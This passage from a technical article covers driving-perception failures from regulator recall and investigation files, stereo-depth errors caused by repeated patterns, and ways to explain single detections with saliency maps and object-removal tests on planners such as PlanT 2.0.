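The opposite error is missing a thin obstacle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers 1,212 driverless cars with software that had led to collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more up to December 2024. CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers* also gives a total of 16. Nobody was injured. Waymo had updated every affected car before the recall in May 2025.

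A chain 5 metres long and 1 cm thick, 30 metres ahead, would appear about 300 pixels long but less than one pixel thick in the camera from the moon example. It would block the whole lane but cover only about 0.009% of the frame. These collisions happened even though Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar. A thin object may also reflect few of the lidar's laser pulses.

That explanation is only a possibility. The report attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded" (ADS is the automated driving system), so the cars may have failed to detect the chains, or detected them and driven on. The report lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported".

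The same doubt applies to a later recall over school buses. Their stop arms and flashing lights are small but should decide what the car does. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions 12 citations between September and November 2025 but no collisions. It describes the remedy as a change in how the system behaves near stopped buses, which could involve detection, planning or both.

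Railway crossings combine a thin barrier with small flashing lights. Origo's *Újabb botrány* (2026) describes a video in which a Tesla using FSD drove through a lowered barrier without slowing as a train approached, and cites at least 40 similar reports to the regulator. The problem seems to have persisted through several software versions. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) relays a driver's account of a car running FSD version 14.3.7 that failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly hit a train. An owner's video can show that the car didn't brake, but not whether the network missed the barrier, missed the lights, or detected both and planned badly.

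### What the regulators' files leave out

The largest public investigation of ignored signals began in October 2025. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), NHTSA opened it into 2.88 million Teslas with FSD after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, cars entered a junction on red and collided with other vehicles. Some owners complained that FSD did not identify signals correctly, and others that it did not stop completely. A misread lamp would explain the first complaint, but the second could equally come from a planning error after the car had detected the correct colour.

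Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that a separate investigation, into FSD in glare, fog and dust, now covers about 3.2 million cars and nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA found that the system did not detect that its view was poor until just before the crashes, and describes crashes in which it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The likely fault here is too little evidence in a large part of the image, rather than one region outweighing the rest.

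Outsiders can't check much of this, because nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page are either fully redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The missing detail matters for cases like the two fatal crashes in TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*, which describes cars that came to a stop on freeways before the impacts. The cause of the stops is not publicly known. It could have been a false red light or stop sign, a false obstacle, or a fault unrelated to the cameras.

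New cases start with just as little evidence. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), dated 9 October, opens a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three video links. The file lists no crashes and reaches no finding yet, so a misread sign is one of several possible causes.

### Repeated patterns that change the measured distance

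A small region can also make a car misjudge how far away a correctly detected object is. Some vehicles and robots measure depth with stereo vision, which uses two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, a larger shift means a closer object, and repetitive patterns create several places that match equally well. For two parallel cameras,

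depth = focal length × distance between the cameras / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match almost as well. The software may then place the object 15 or 7.5 metres away.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) announced that this weakness affects several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system behind it underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. A small, well-placed pattern can be enough, and fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without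 an attacker.

However, repetition does not always work. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a patch with a simply repeated pattern left the estimated depth at 7.1 metres when the true depth was 7 metres. The pattern's arrangement and the matching method evidently matter, but the university's announcement gives no error rates to show how much.

The Florida team also developed defences. They added a step to conventional algorithms that recognises repeated patterns and stops the software from choosing the wrong match, and they modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the approach in simulation and on a real vehicle, and will present the study in November.

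## Saliency maps for a single detection and how to test them

A saliency map is an image overlay that scores how much each region contributed to a model's output. An engineer who has the detector and the recorded frame of a false detection, such as the moon taken for a traffic light, can use a saliency map to look for the pixels that caused it. Most methods for making these maps were developed for classifiers and must be adapted to explain one bounding box among many. A map can also look convincing and be wrong, so researchers have developed tests for them.

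### Why a classifier's map does not suit a detector

A classifier's map only has to explain one score for the whole image, while a detector returns many boxes at once. *PhaseWin* (2026) also lists post-processing, such as non-maximum suppression, as one reason a detection is harder to explain than a class label.

Suppose a detector reports four pedestrians, but one of them is a post. A saliency map for the class "person" highlights whatever raised the score for "person" anywhere in the image, including the three real people. To see why the detector labeled the post a person, an engineer needs a map for that detection alone.

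The position of the box may also need explaining. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) show a case where an umbrella's handle made a detector draw too large a box.

Covering part of an image also changes the whole list of boxes. Some move by a few pixels, some disappear and new ones appear. A method that measures the effect of covering regions therefore needs a rule for choosing which box in the new list to compare with the original one.

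### How D-RISE works

Petsiuk's team solved this problem with a method called D-RISE. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, had already explained classifiers by hiding random parts of an image, and D-RISE does the same for a single box. It needs no access to the network's weights, only the ability to run the detector on altered images:

1. Make N random masks. Each starts as a coarse grid, for example 16 by 16 cells, in which every cell is visible with a probability of 0.5. The software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which softens its edges, and shifts it by a random amount.
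2. Describe the detection as a target, with its box, its class (a probability of 1 for that class and 0 for all others) and an objectness, or P(object), of 1.
3. Multiply the image by each mask, which turns the hidden parts black, and run the detector on the result.
4. Compare the target with every box from that run. The highest similarity becomes the weight w of that mask.
5. Multiply each mask M by its weight and add up the results:

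map = w(1) × M(1) + w(2) × M(2) + … + w(N) × M(N)

The similarity in the fourth step is

similarity = IoU × class agreement × objectness

Class agreement is the cosine similarity between the two sets of class probabilities, which is 1 when they are in the same proportions and 0 when they have no class in common. Suppose the target is a stop sign, and a masked image produces a box with an IoU of 0.8, an objectness of 0.9, and class probabilities of 0.75 for "stop sign" and 0.25 for "speed limit". The class agreement is 0.75 / √(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.95, and the similarity is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.68. Because D-RISE multiplies the three parts, one low value makes the similarity low. Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, don't provide an objectness score, so the formula omits it for them.

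### A case with four masks

Suppose a detector has mistaken the moon for a traffic light, and the frame has only four regions: the moon, a lamp post, some trees and the road. Each mask leaves two regions visible.

| Visible regions | IoU | Class agreement | Objectness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, post | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Moon, road | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| Post, trees | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
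| Trees, road | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A region's score is the sum of the weights of all masks that left it visible. The moon gets 0.79 + 0.61 = 1.40, the post 0.88, the road 0.62 and the trees 0.10. The moon correctly scores highest, but the road scores six times as high as the trees only because one mask happened to show it together with the moon.

Two pairs of regions are still missing. If the moon with the trees gives 0.61 and the post with the road gives 0.09, the scores become 2.01 for the moon, 0.97 for the post and 0.71 each for the road and the trees. The road and the trees now have equal scores, as they should. Neither score is close to zero, because each region was visible with the moon once, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

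### The cost, and the problem of small objects

A real image has far more cells, and D-RISE needs thousands of masks to average out such coincidences. Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 for most of their examples. On an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor for data centres, this took about 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. The same 5,000 runs can produce a saliency map for every box in the image, but processing one second of video at 20 frames per second would still take over 23 minutes with YOLOv3, so the method suits selected frames.

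For driving, the coarse grid is probably a bigger limitation than the amount of computation. On a 1920 by 1080 pixel frame, each cell of a 16 by 16 grid measures about 120 by 67 pixels, and a traffic light of 20 by 40 pixels fills a tenth of it. The random shifts add some detail, but the map can hardly separate the light from the pole and the sky beside it. Petsiuk's team used 30 by 30 cells for some images, but these maps had more speckles because a finer grid needs more masks. An engineer could first use a coarse map to check that nothing far from the box matters, then apply a fine grid only to a crop around the box.

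### Explaining missed objects and a planted error

Since the engineer supplies the target, it can also be a box that the detector missed. In one photograph, the detector missed a backpack, and the map for the missing box highlighted the straps. The network had apparently found useful features, so the detection may have been lost at a later stage. If the map for a missed stop sign highlighted nothing relevant, the network probably never learned the necessary features.

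When a detector gives an object the wrong class, D-RISE can make one map for the reported class and one for the correct class and take the difference between the two. When a detector labelled a television as a microwave, this comparison suggested that the surroundings had caused the error.

The best evidence that D-RISE can find a small cause comes from an error the researchers planted. They added a coloured dot to a corner of every box around a fire hydrant or a stop sign in COCO, and trained YOLOv3 on these images. On test images without dots, the scores for the two classes were 11% and 13% lower than those of a normally trained detector. When the researchers placed a dot away from any hydrant, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant on empty background, and the map highlighted the dot. The average of the maps for many hydrants also had a bright spot in the corner where the dot had been,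 which an engineer could have noticed without knowing about the dots.

These are individual examples, so they don't show how often D-RISE finds such a cause. The cause is also unclear in one of them, where the detector labelled a hydrant as a bottle. According to the figure's caption, it did so because of a dot in the image, but according to the main text, it did so because the top of the hydrant looks like the top of a bottle.

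### What Grad-CAM and ODAM need from the network

Gradient methods replace the thousands of runs with one calculation inside the network. They need its weights and feature maps, so they don't work on a system that only returns boxes. They also can't explain a missed object directly, because they need an existing output to start from.

Grad-CAM, which was made for classifiers, uses the feature map of a late layer. This map has many channels, and each responds to a different pattern. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, describe the calculation. Grad-CAM finds the gradient of the class score Y for every cell (i, j) of every channel k, averages it over all cells to get one weight per channel, and adds up the weighted channels:

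w(k) = average over all cells of ∂Y / ∂A(i, j, k)

H(i, j) = sum over all channels of w(k) × A(i, j, k)

Here A holds the values of the feature map and H is the saliency map. Averaging the gradient discards the information about where in the image it was high. ODAM, a method designed for detectors, keeps a separate weight for every cell:

H(i, j) = max(0, sum over all channels of w(i, j, k) × A(i, j, k))

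where w(i, j, k) is the gradient at that cell after some smoothing over its neighbours.

Suppose one channel responds to people and has a value of 5 in each of two cells, one per pedestrian. For the left pedestrian's box, the gradient is 0.4 in the left cell and 0 in the right cell. If these are the only cells, Grad-CAM's weight for the channel is 0.2, and both pedestrians score 1. Without smoothing, ODAM gives the left pedestrian a score of 2 and the right one 0.

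Y can be any number that the detector outputs, so ODAM can also explain a single edge of a box. With the FCOS detector, ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per map, while D-RISE took about three minutes per image. People could also tell more easily which object an ODAM map belonged to. In photographs of crowds, users identified the right person in 94.0% of cases with ODAM, 60.7% with D-RISE and 14.2% with Grad-CAM.

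However, a gradient can miss a region that only matters when it disappears completely, an effect that D-RISE measures directly.

### Scoring a map by deletion and insertion

Two common tests check whether the regions a map ranks highest affect the output. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and reruns the network after each step. If the map is good, confidence drops quickly, so the area under the confidence curve is small. Insertion starts with a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. In this test, a good map leads to a quick rise in confidence and a large area under the curve.

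The table shows invented results for two maps of the same detection.

| Confidence after changing this share of pixels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, map A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| Insertion, map B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

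The area is the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring values, multiplied by the step width. For the first row, this gives 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.075 + 0.025) = 0.225. Map A is better on both tests.

Researchers plot different quantities on these curves, so scores from different papers are not comparable. Petsiuk and colleagues plotted similarity to the original detection and reported a deletion score of 0.044 for D-RISE on YOLOv3. Zhao and Chan plotted the percentage of the original confidence that remained and reported a score of 73.35 for D-RISE on FCOS.

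The deletion test also barely penalizes ranking errors when the object is small. If the map ranks a traffic light that covers 0.039% of the frame first, the light disappears almost at once. If the map wrongly ranks 2% of the frame above the light, the deletion area rises by only about 0.02, although that 2% is about 50 times as large as the light. For small objects, it would be better to run the test on a crop or to remove only a few pixels at a time at the beginning.

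### What the pointing game rewards

The pointing game counts a hit when the highest point of a saliency map lies on the labelled object, either inside its box or inside its exact outline. The score is the share of maps that hit. Zhao and Chan reported it alongside the other two tests, for objects that the detector had found with an IoU above 0.9.

| FCOS on COCO, from Zhao and Chan | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game, inside the box |
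|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.79 | 36.78 | 26.7% |
| D-RISE | 73.35 | 43.35 | 82.6% |
| ODAM | 72.68 | 50.33 | 91.9% |
| ODAM, retrained detector | 74.45 | 46.66 | 93.3% |

For the last row, Zhao and Chan trained the detector so that its maps for different objects would overlap less. The maps then did better at the pointing game but worse at deletion and insertion. The researchers suspect a general trade-off, because a map that clearly separates one object from the rest leaves out any context the detector used. But retraining also changed the detector itself, so its maps may have done worse at deletion and insertion for other reasons.

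The pointing game assumes that a detector uses the object itself. If a detector reports a hydrant because of a dot beside it, a faithful map should highlight the dot, but the game would count that as a miss. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko make the same objection, using the example of a classifier that recognises a car by the road under it.

The game is also too easy when the network is a detector, because a detector already supplies a box. A program that marks the centre of every correct box would score nearly 100% without examining the network. A false detection has no labelled object to hit, so the game can't test the maps that an engineer needs most when investigating an error.

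D-RISE scored only 1.5% at the pointing game in photographs of crowds. Zhao and Chan explain that the class probabilities contain little information when a dataset has few classes. With a single class, the cosine similarity between class probabilities is always 1, so D-RISE can fail to distinguish overlapping boxes for different people. This would be a problem for a detector that only finds pedestrians.

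### The strongest methods of 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods search for the best regions instead of masking at random. VPS, for example, divides the image into regions and finds the one that does most to restore the detection. It then repeatedly adds the region that helps most in combination with those already chosen, until it has ranked them all. With 50 regions, this means testing 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 combinations. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) reports an average of 2,548.8 runs for VPS on Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text. This is about twice the number of combinations, probably because VPS tests both keeping and removing each one. PhaseWin, the paper's faster search, took 536.8 runs, but its insertion score was 0.4785, compared with 0.5195 for VPS.

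Adding one region at a time can fail when the detection depends on a combination of regions. Suppose the moon and the post each give a confidence of 0.1 alone but 0.9 together, while a tree alone gives 0.2. The search picks the tree first, so its first two regions can't be the moon and the post. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called TRACE, which tests random sets of a fixed number of regions, keeps the best sets and samples more sets like them.

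Applying a single TRACE mask corrected 94.44% of one vision-language model's false answers and 96.00% of another's on RePOPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture. Damaging an image might by itself turn a wrong "yes" into a "no", so these rates are most informative when compared with the rates for random masks of the same size. The tests covered classifiers and vision-language models, and repeating them on a driving detector's false boxes would be useful.

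*EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) introduced a faster method that works only for detection transformers. For each box, it combines the attention weights of the box's object query from several layers into a map. This requires no extra runs and no gradients. However, researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a decision. Xiang, Li and Dai compared the method with older ones on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes at 2048 by 1024 pixels.

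| Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, from Xiang, Li and Dai | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.006 | 1.9% | 0.53 |
| ODAM | 0.153 | 0.139 | 64.8% | 0.54 |
| D-RISE (2,000 masks) | 0.142 | 0.171 | 45.8% | 16.0 |
| VPS (50 regions) | 0.163 | 0.087 | 9.6% | 238.4 |
| EIVE | 0.156 | 0.235 | 99.8% | 0.37 |

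EIVE was the fastest and had the best insertion score, while D-RISE had the best deletion score. On the everyday photographs of COCO, VPS had the best deletion score for the same detector. VPS probably did worse on street scenes because 50 regions are too few. Each covers about 205 by 205 pixels, which is larger than most signs and distant pedestrians.

EIVE's score of 99.8% in the pointing game is less informative than it looks, because deformable attention samples only a few points around a reference position for each query. A map made from these points will tend to fall on the object whether or not they determined the class.

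The results also depend on the detector. With the original DETR on the same street scenes, no method had an insertion score above 0.011, so EIVE's narrow lead (0.0109 against 0.0108 for VPS) means very little. Xiang's team, who were evaluating their own method, explained only correct detections with confidence and IoU both above 0.5. Neither these results nor Zhao and Chan's show which method works best on a false detection.

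### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

Some saliency maps look much like the output of a simple program that traces the edges in a photograph without using a neural network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed two checks.

The first check replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and moving back towards the image. The network can no longer recognise anything, so its map should change completely. If the map stays the same, it can't help anyone find a fault in what the network learned. The second check trains the network on images whose labels have been shuffled. The network memorises them, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but does no better than guessing on new ones. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

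Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network. Giving the network random weights did not change the maps from either of these two failing methods.

Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as a blank image gradually changes into the real one, then multiplies the total by the real image. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, its maps still showed the outline of a bird, but their positive and negative values were no longer related to the original ones. Someone looking only at the outline would miss this change. The outline remains because multiplying by the pixel values makes the image show through whatever the network does.

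*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the checks to Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of each, on three detectors. It measured how much the maps changed when the detectors were given random weights.

| Score with random weights, from Padmanabhan and colleagues | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
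|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The smoothed versions had the same scores. With Guided Backpropagation on Faster R-CNN, the maps kept a checkerboard pattern even when all weights were random. The same method did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, the units where Guided Backpropagation removes negative gradients. Without them, the method behaves like a plain gradient. An engineer therefore has to repeat the check for each combination of method and detector.

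The study used 15 images for this check, which is too few to rank detectors, and the researchers scored the maps partly by eye. Their findings are also inconsistent. They report in the results section that every method passes the check with random weights, because all the maps changed, but conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both checks. The experiment with shuffled labels used SSD, trained on images of marine debris, so it can't show that EfficientDet-D0 passes that check.

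Petsiuk and colleagues report that D-RISE's maps became unintelligible when they randomized the detector's weights. A method that reruns the detector is almost guaranteed to pass this test, because a random network is unlikely to return boxes like the target. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network, and the map could still highlight the wrong region.

### How a sensible-looking map can mislead

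People tend to trust a map that highlights what they would have looked at themselves. Zhao and Chan asked users which of four maps gave the most reasonable insight into a detection, and the users chose ODAM's in 53.8% of cases and D-RISE's in 35.1%. These choices measure how convincing the maps are. If a detector used a tree to find a stop sign, users might well prefer an incorrect map that highlights the sign.

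A saliency map that highlights the right area doesn't show that the network works. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) adapted a network that steers from camera images to Australian roads, where cars drive on the left, and wanted it to rely more on the left side of the road. The version trained only on mirrored American images had 75% of its saliency there, the highest share of the four versions, but also by far the largest steering error (a mean squared error of 930). The best version had 53% on the left and an error of 3.5. These shares exclude the sky, trees and surrounding objects, so they would not reveal a shortcut based on the background, even though all four versions gave it some weight.

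Masks can also mislead by creating evidence that was not in the image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko warn that if the visible part of a plain grey image is oval, a classifier may report a balloon. In a traffic scene, a round opening in a mask could resemble a signal lamp or a round sign, and a black area around a bright spot could resemble the housing of a traffic light. D-RISE keeps the most similar box from each run, so a box caused by the mask can add to the map.

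The choice of filling affects the test result. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings, so blurring does not fully hide it. For this reason, RISE blurred the image for insertion but used a constant colour for deletion.

A detection can depend on one detail of an object even when the saliency map is accurate and centred on that object. D-RISE showed that a detector recognised a laptop by its Apple logo and cats mainly by their faces. The logo and the faces lie inside the bounding boxes, so they count as hits in the pointing game. But the detector might miss the laptop if a sticker covered the logo.

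If a speed limit sign 80 pixels wide fits inside one cell of the mask grid, the saliency map shows a bright spot on the sign whether the network used the whole sign, one digit or a sticker on that digit. The engineer needs a finer map of the sign to distinguish these cases.

### Investigating one false detection

An engineer who wants to explain one false box could combine these methods as follows:

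1. Reproduce the error. Run the detector on the exact frame it received in the car, after any resizing, and check that the false box appears. If it doesn't, look for the cause in the tracker, the map or a sign stored in memory.
2. Make two maps for that box. Use ODAM if the weights are available, and D-RISE with a coarse grid over the whole frame. If the object is real but has the wrong class, also make a map for the correct class and compare the two.
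3. Check the maps. Randomise the detector's weights and confirm that the ODAM map changes. Repeat D-RISE with new random masks and see whether the same region stands out.
4. Cover the highlighted region and record the confidence. Do this with a constant colour, with blur and with plausible background, as in tests that remove whole objects. Then cover other regions of the same size for comparison.
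5. Narrow the region down. Repeat D-RISE with a fine grid on a crop, and cover small parts of the region alone and in pairs. The search for sufficient input subsets can test whether a few pixels are enough.
6. Look for the same feature in ordinary photographs without the reported object, and run the detector on them. This avoids the artificial edges of masks and pasted regions.
7. Repeat the test on other false boxes of the same class, and average their maps to look for a shared cause.

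Suppose the false traffic light has a confidence of 0.90. Covering the moon with any of the three fillings lowers it to between 0.05 and 0.12, while covering ten other regions of the same size never lowers it below 0.85. This box then depends on the moon. If the detector also reports a traffic light in 30 of 100 other photographs with a low moon, but in only one of 100 similar photographs without the moon, the error is common enough to justify adding such scenes to the training data. If instead the confidence falls with the grey filling but stays at 0.88 with plausible sky, the grey patch probably caused the drop, and the engineer should return to the maps and test the next region.

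## Removing objects to see which ones change the driving decision

A saliency map can show which pixels produced one box, but a car may detect 40 objects and respond to only two of them. To explain why the car braked, an engineer has to find those two. In counterfactual removal, the engineer takes one object out of the scene, keeps the rest fixed, runs the planner again and measures how much its output changes. Guo's team did this on 81 frames by deleting objects from SparseDrive's internal features. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) did it on more than 80,000 simulated scenes and used the results to check a less compute-intensive method, which infers an object's importance from the planner's attention weights.

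### Deleting one object from a list

The planner in these tests was PlanT 2.0, which Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) designed so that researchers could easily change its input. It receives a list of nearby objects from the driving simulator CARLA, with each object's class, position and heading, rather than camera images. The network turns each object into a token. It also receives the road layout, the speed limit and the route. It outputs eight waypoints a quarter of a second apart, which determine the car's speed, and 20 path points a metre apart, which determine its steering. PlanT 2.0 learned to drive by imitating a rule-based program on about 500,000 samples.

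Deleting an object from a photograph leaves a gap that something has to fill, while deleting one from a list leaves no trace in the scene. However, PlanT 2.0's output depends slightly on the order of the list. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured this effect by reordering the objects without removing any. In 99% of cases, the planned speed changed by no more than 2.0 m/s and the path by no more than 1.5 metres. They therefore define an object's relevance as

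R = max(speed change / 2.0 m/s, path change / 1.5 m)

where the path change is the average distance between matching points on the two planned paths. An object is relevant if R is greater than 1.

Suppose that removing a slow van raises the planned speed by 5 m/s and shifts the path by 0.6 metres. The two ratios are 2.5 and 0.4, so R is 2.5 and the van is relevant. On a road with two lanes in each direction, the planner might overtake the same van instead of braking. Removing it might then change the speed by only 0.5 m/s but the path by 2.4 metres, which gives an R of 1.6, so the van is still relevant.

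The limits are coarse, since 2.0 m/s is 7.2 km/h. If a cyclist makes the planner slow the car by 1.8 m/s and move it over by 1.2 metres, R is 0.9 and the cyclist counts as irrelevant, although a passenger would probably notice both changes.

Removing objects one at a time requires running the planner once for the full scene and once more for each object. The original PlanT took about 11 milliseconds per run on a desktop graphics card, so a scene with 30 objects would take about a third of a second. That is fast enough for analysing recordings but slow for a car in traffic. Attention weights require almost no extra computation, because the planner calculates them anyway.

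### Three ways to combine attention weights

PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight attention heads (parallel attention calculations) each, so there are 64 attention weights for every pair of object and output token. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared three ways of combining them:

- **Last** averages the eight heads of the final layer and ignores the other layers.
- **Sum** adds up all 64 weights.
- **Rollout** averages the heads within each layer, adds an identity matrix to represent what each token keeps from the layer before, and multiplies the matrices of all layers. This also includes information that reaches the output by way of other tokens.

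For each method, they added an object's scores over the two waypoints that set the speed and all the path points.

To decide how many objects to call relevant, they ranked the objects by score, divided each score by the next one down, and looked for the first ratio above a threshold β. They counted the higher-scoring object in that pair, and every object ranked above it, as relevant. For example, scores of 6.0, 5.0, 2.4 and 2.3 give ratios of 1.2, 2.1 and 1.04. With β = 2.0, the first two objects are relevant, but with β = 1.1, only the first is. A low β therefore selects at least one object in almost every scene, but often only one.

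The researchers measured the recall and precision of each method's selections, counting objects with R above 1 as the correct answers. The last-layer score was worst on both at every threshold. Sum had higher recall than rollout but lower precision. They explain that multiplication favours objects that receive attention in many layers, while addition also gives a high score to objects that receive strong attention in only a few heads. Only some of those objects affect the plan.

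### How often the sum score was right

The table gives the sum score's results at two different thresholds, the one with the best recall (β = 1.1) and the one with the best precision (β = 2.0).

| Sum score, from Lusvarghi and Gozalvez | Straight road, one lane each way | Straight road, several lanes each way | Intersection, one lane each way | Intersection, several lanes each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
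| Recall, one relevant object (β = 1.1) | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects (β = 1.1) | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object selected (β = 2.0) | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects selected (β = 2.0) | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

On a straight road with one lane in each direction, usually only the object directly ahead matters, and it tends to get the most attention. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0 learned this in training, because the program it imitates sets its speed based on the object ahead. But that object gets attention even when it is driving away too fast to matter. Nearly three quarters of the single objects selected on these roads had no effect above the noise limit.

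The same tendency causes misses at intersections. In one scene, the sum score selected a vehicle ahead that was already leaving the intersection and missed one crossing the car's path.

The recall of about 48% with two relevant objects is harder to interpret. If the rule selects only the top object and that object is relevant, recall is exactly 50%. A method that always ranked the two relevant objects first and second, but selected only the first, would score about the same as those in the table. The researchers attribute the low recall to attention's limited ability to identify several objects, and they show a scene in which two slow vehicles block both lanes and the score selects only the one in the car's own lane. They may be right, but at β = 1.1 the stopping rule could account for much of the loss. A fairer test would give the method the number of relevant objects and check whether it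 ranks those objects at the top.

### The case for attention

The original *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) gave evidence that attention identifies the right object. It ranked the vehicles in each simulated scene by the sum of their attention weights, then let a rule-based driver control the car while seeing only the top-ranked vehicle. If attention picks the vehicle that matters most, this driver should do almost as well as when it sees everything.

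A rule-based driver that saw only the vehicle to which PlanT gave most attention kept 96.8% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.1% when it saw only the nearest vehicle. It kept 82.8% when removing vehicles one at a time from the input of PlanCNN, a convolutional planner, determined which one it saw. This does not show that attention is better than removal, because the two methods ran on different planners and PlanCNN may have relied on the wrong vehicles more often. The test also suits a method that picks one object, since the rule-based driver brakes for a single vehicle at a time. Even so, a driver that keeps nearly its whole score must have seen a sufficient reason to brake in most situations where it needed to. Renz and colleagues also found failures, such as a scene in which PlanT gave most attention to a vehicle close behind and missed the relevant one.

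A comparison with human judgement gives attention weaker support. In *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) showed 409 short videos of simulated traffic to 188 people with US driving licences. At least five people watched each video and marked the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they took over the car at the end. An object counted as important if three or more people marked it.

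| Agreement with human labels, from Gupta and colleagues | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Every object equally important | 0.159 |
| Removal alone | 0.466 |
| PlanT's attention | 0.572 |
| Nearest objects first | 0.630 |
| Removal plus imagined changes of speed and lane | 0.710 |

Attention did better than removal but worse than ranking objects by distance. Removal scored low partly because people also marked objects that did not yet affect the car but soon might. The full method therefore also checks whether a vehicle would hit the car if it stopped suddenly, sped up or changed lanes.

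Lusvarghi and Gozalvez reply that the first test measures how well a different driver does with PlanT's choice and the second measures what people consider important, so neither measures what affected PlanT. I find this convincing when the goal is to explain a particular decision. If PlanT brakes because of a harmless parked car, an explanation that matches people's labels will be wrong, however sensible the labels are. Attention is still useful for choosing which objects to remove first, as long as the engineer then removes them.

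### When either of two objects would be enough

Removal has a blind spot of its own. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, describe two pedestrians who both block a car's path. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still blocks the way. If the car would otherwise drive at 8 m/s, the results might be:

| Pedestrians in the scene | Planned speed | R for what was removed |
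|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 m/s | – |
| Only the first | 0 m/s | 0 |
| Only the second | 0 m/s | 0 |
| Neither | 8 m/s | 4 |

The two pedestrians are the only reason the car stops, but removing one at a time would make both seem irrelevant, because the car would still stop for the other. By contrast, when two slow vehicles block both lanes, the car slows down only if both are present, so removing either one changes its decision.

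This may explain part of the conflict over attention. Suppose a car stops behind another car at a red light. It would still slow down for the light if the car ahead were removed, so the removal test can give the car ahead a low relevance. If attention selects the car ahead, that counts as an error in the 2026 study. It would count as a success in the 2022 test, because a driver who sees only that car also brakes. It is unknown how many of the low precision figures come from such cases.

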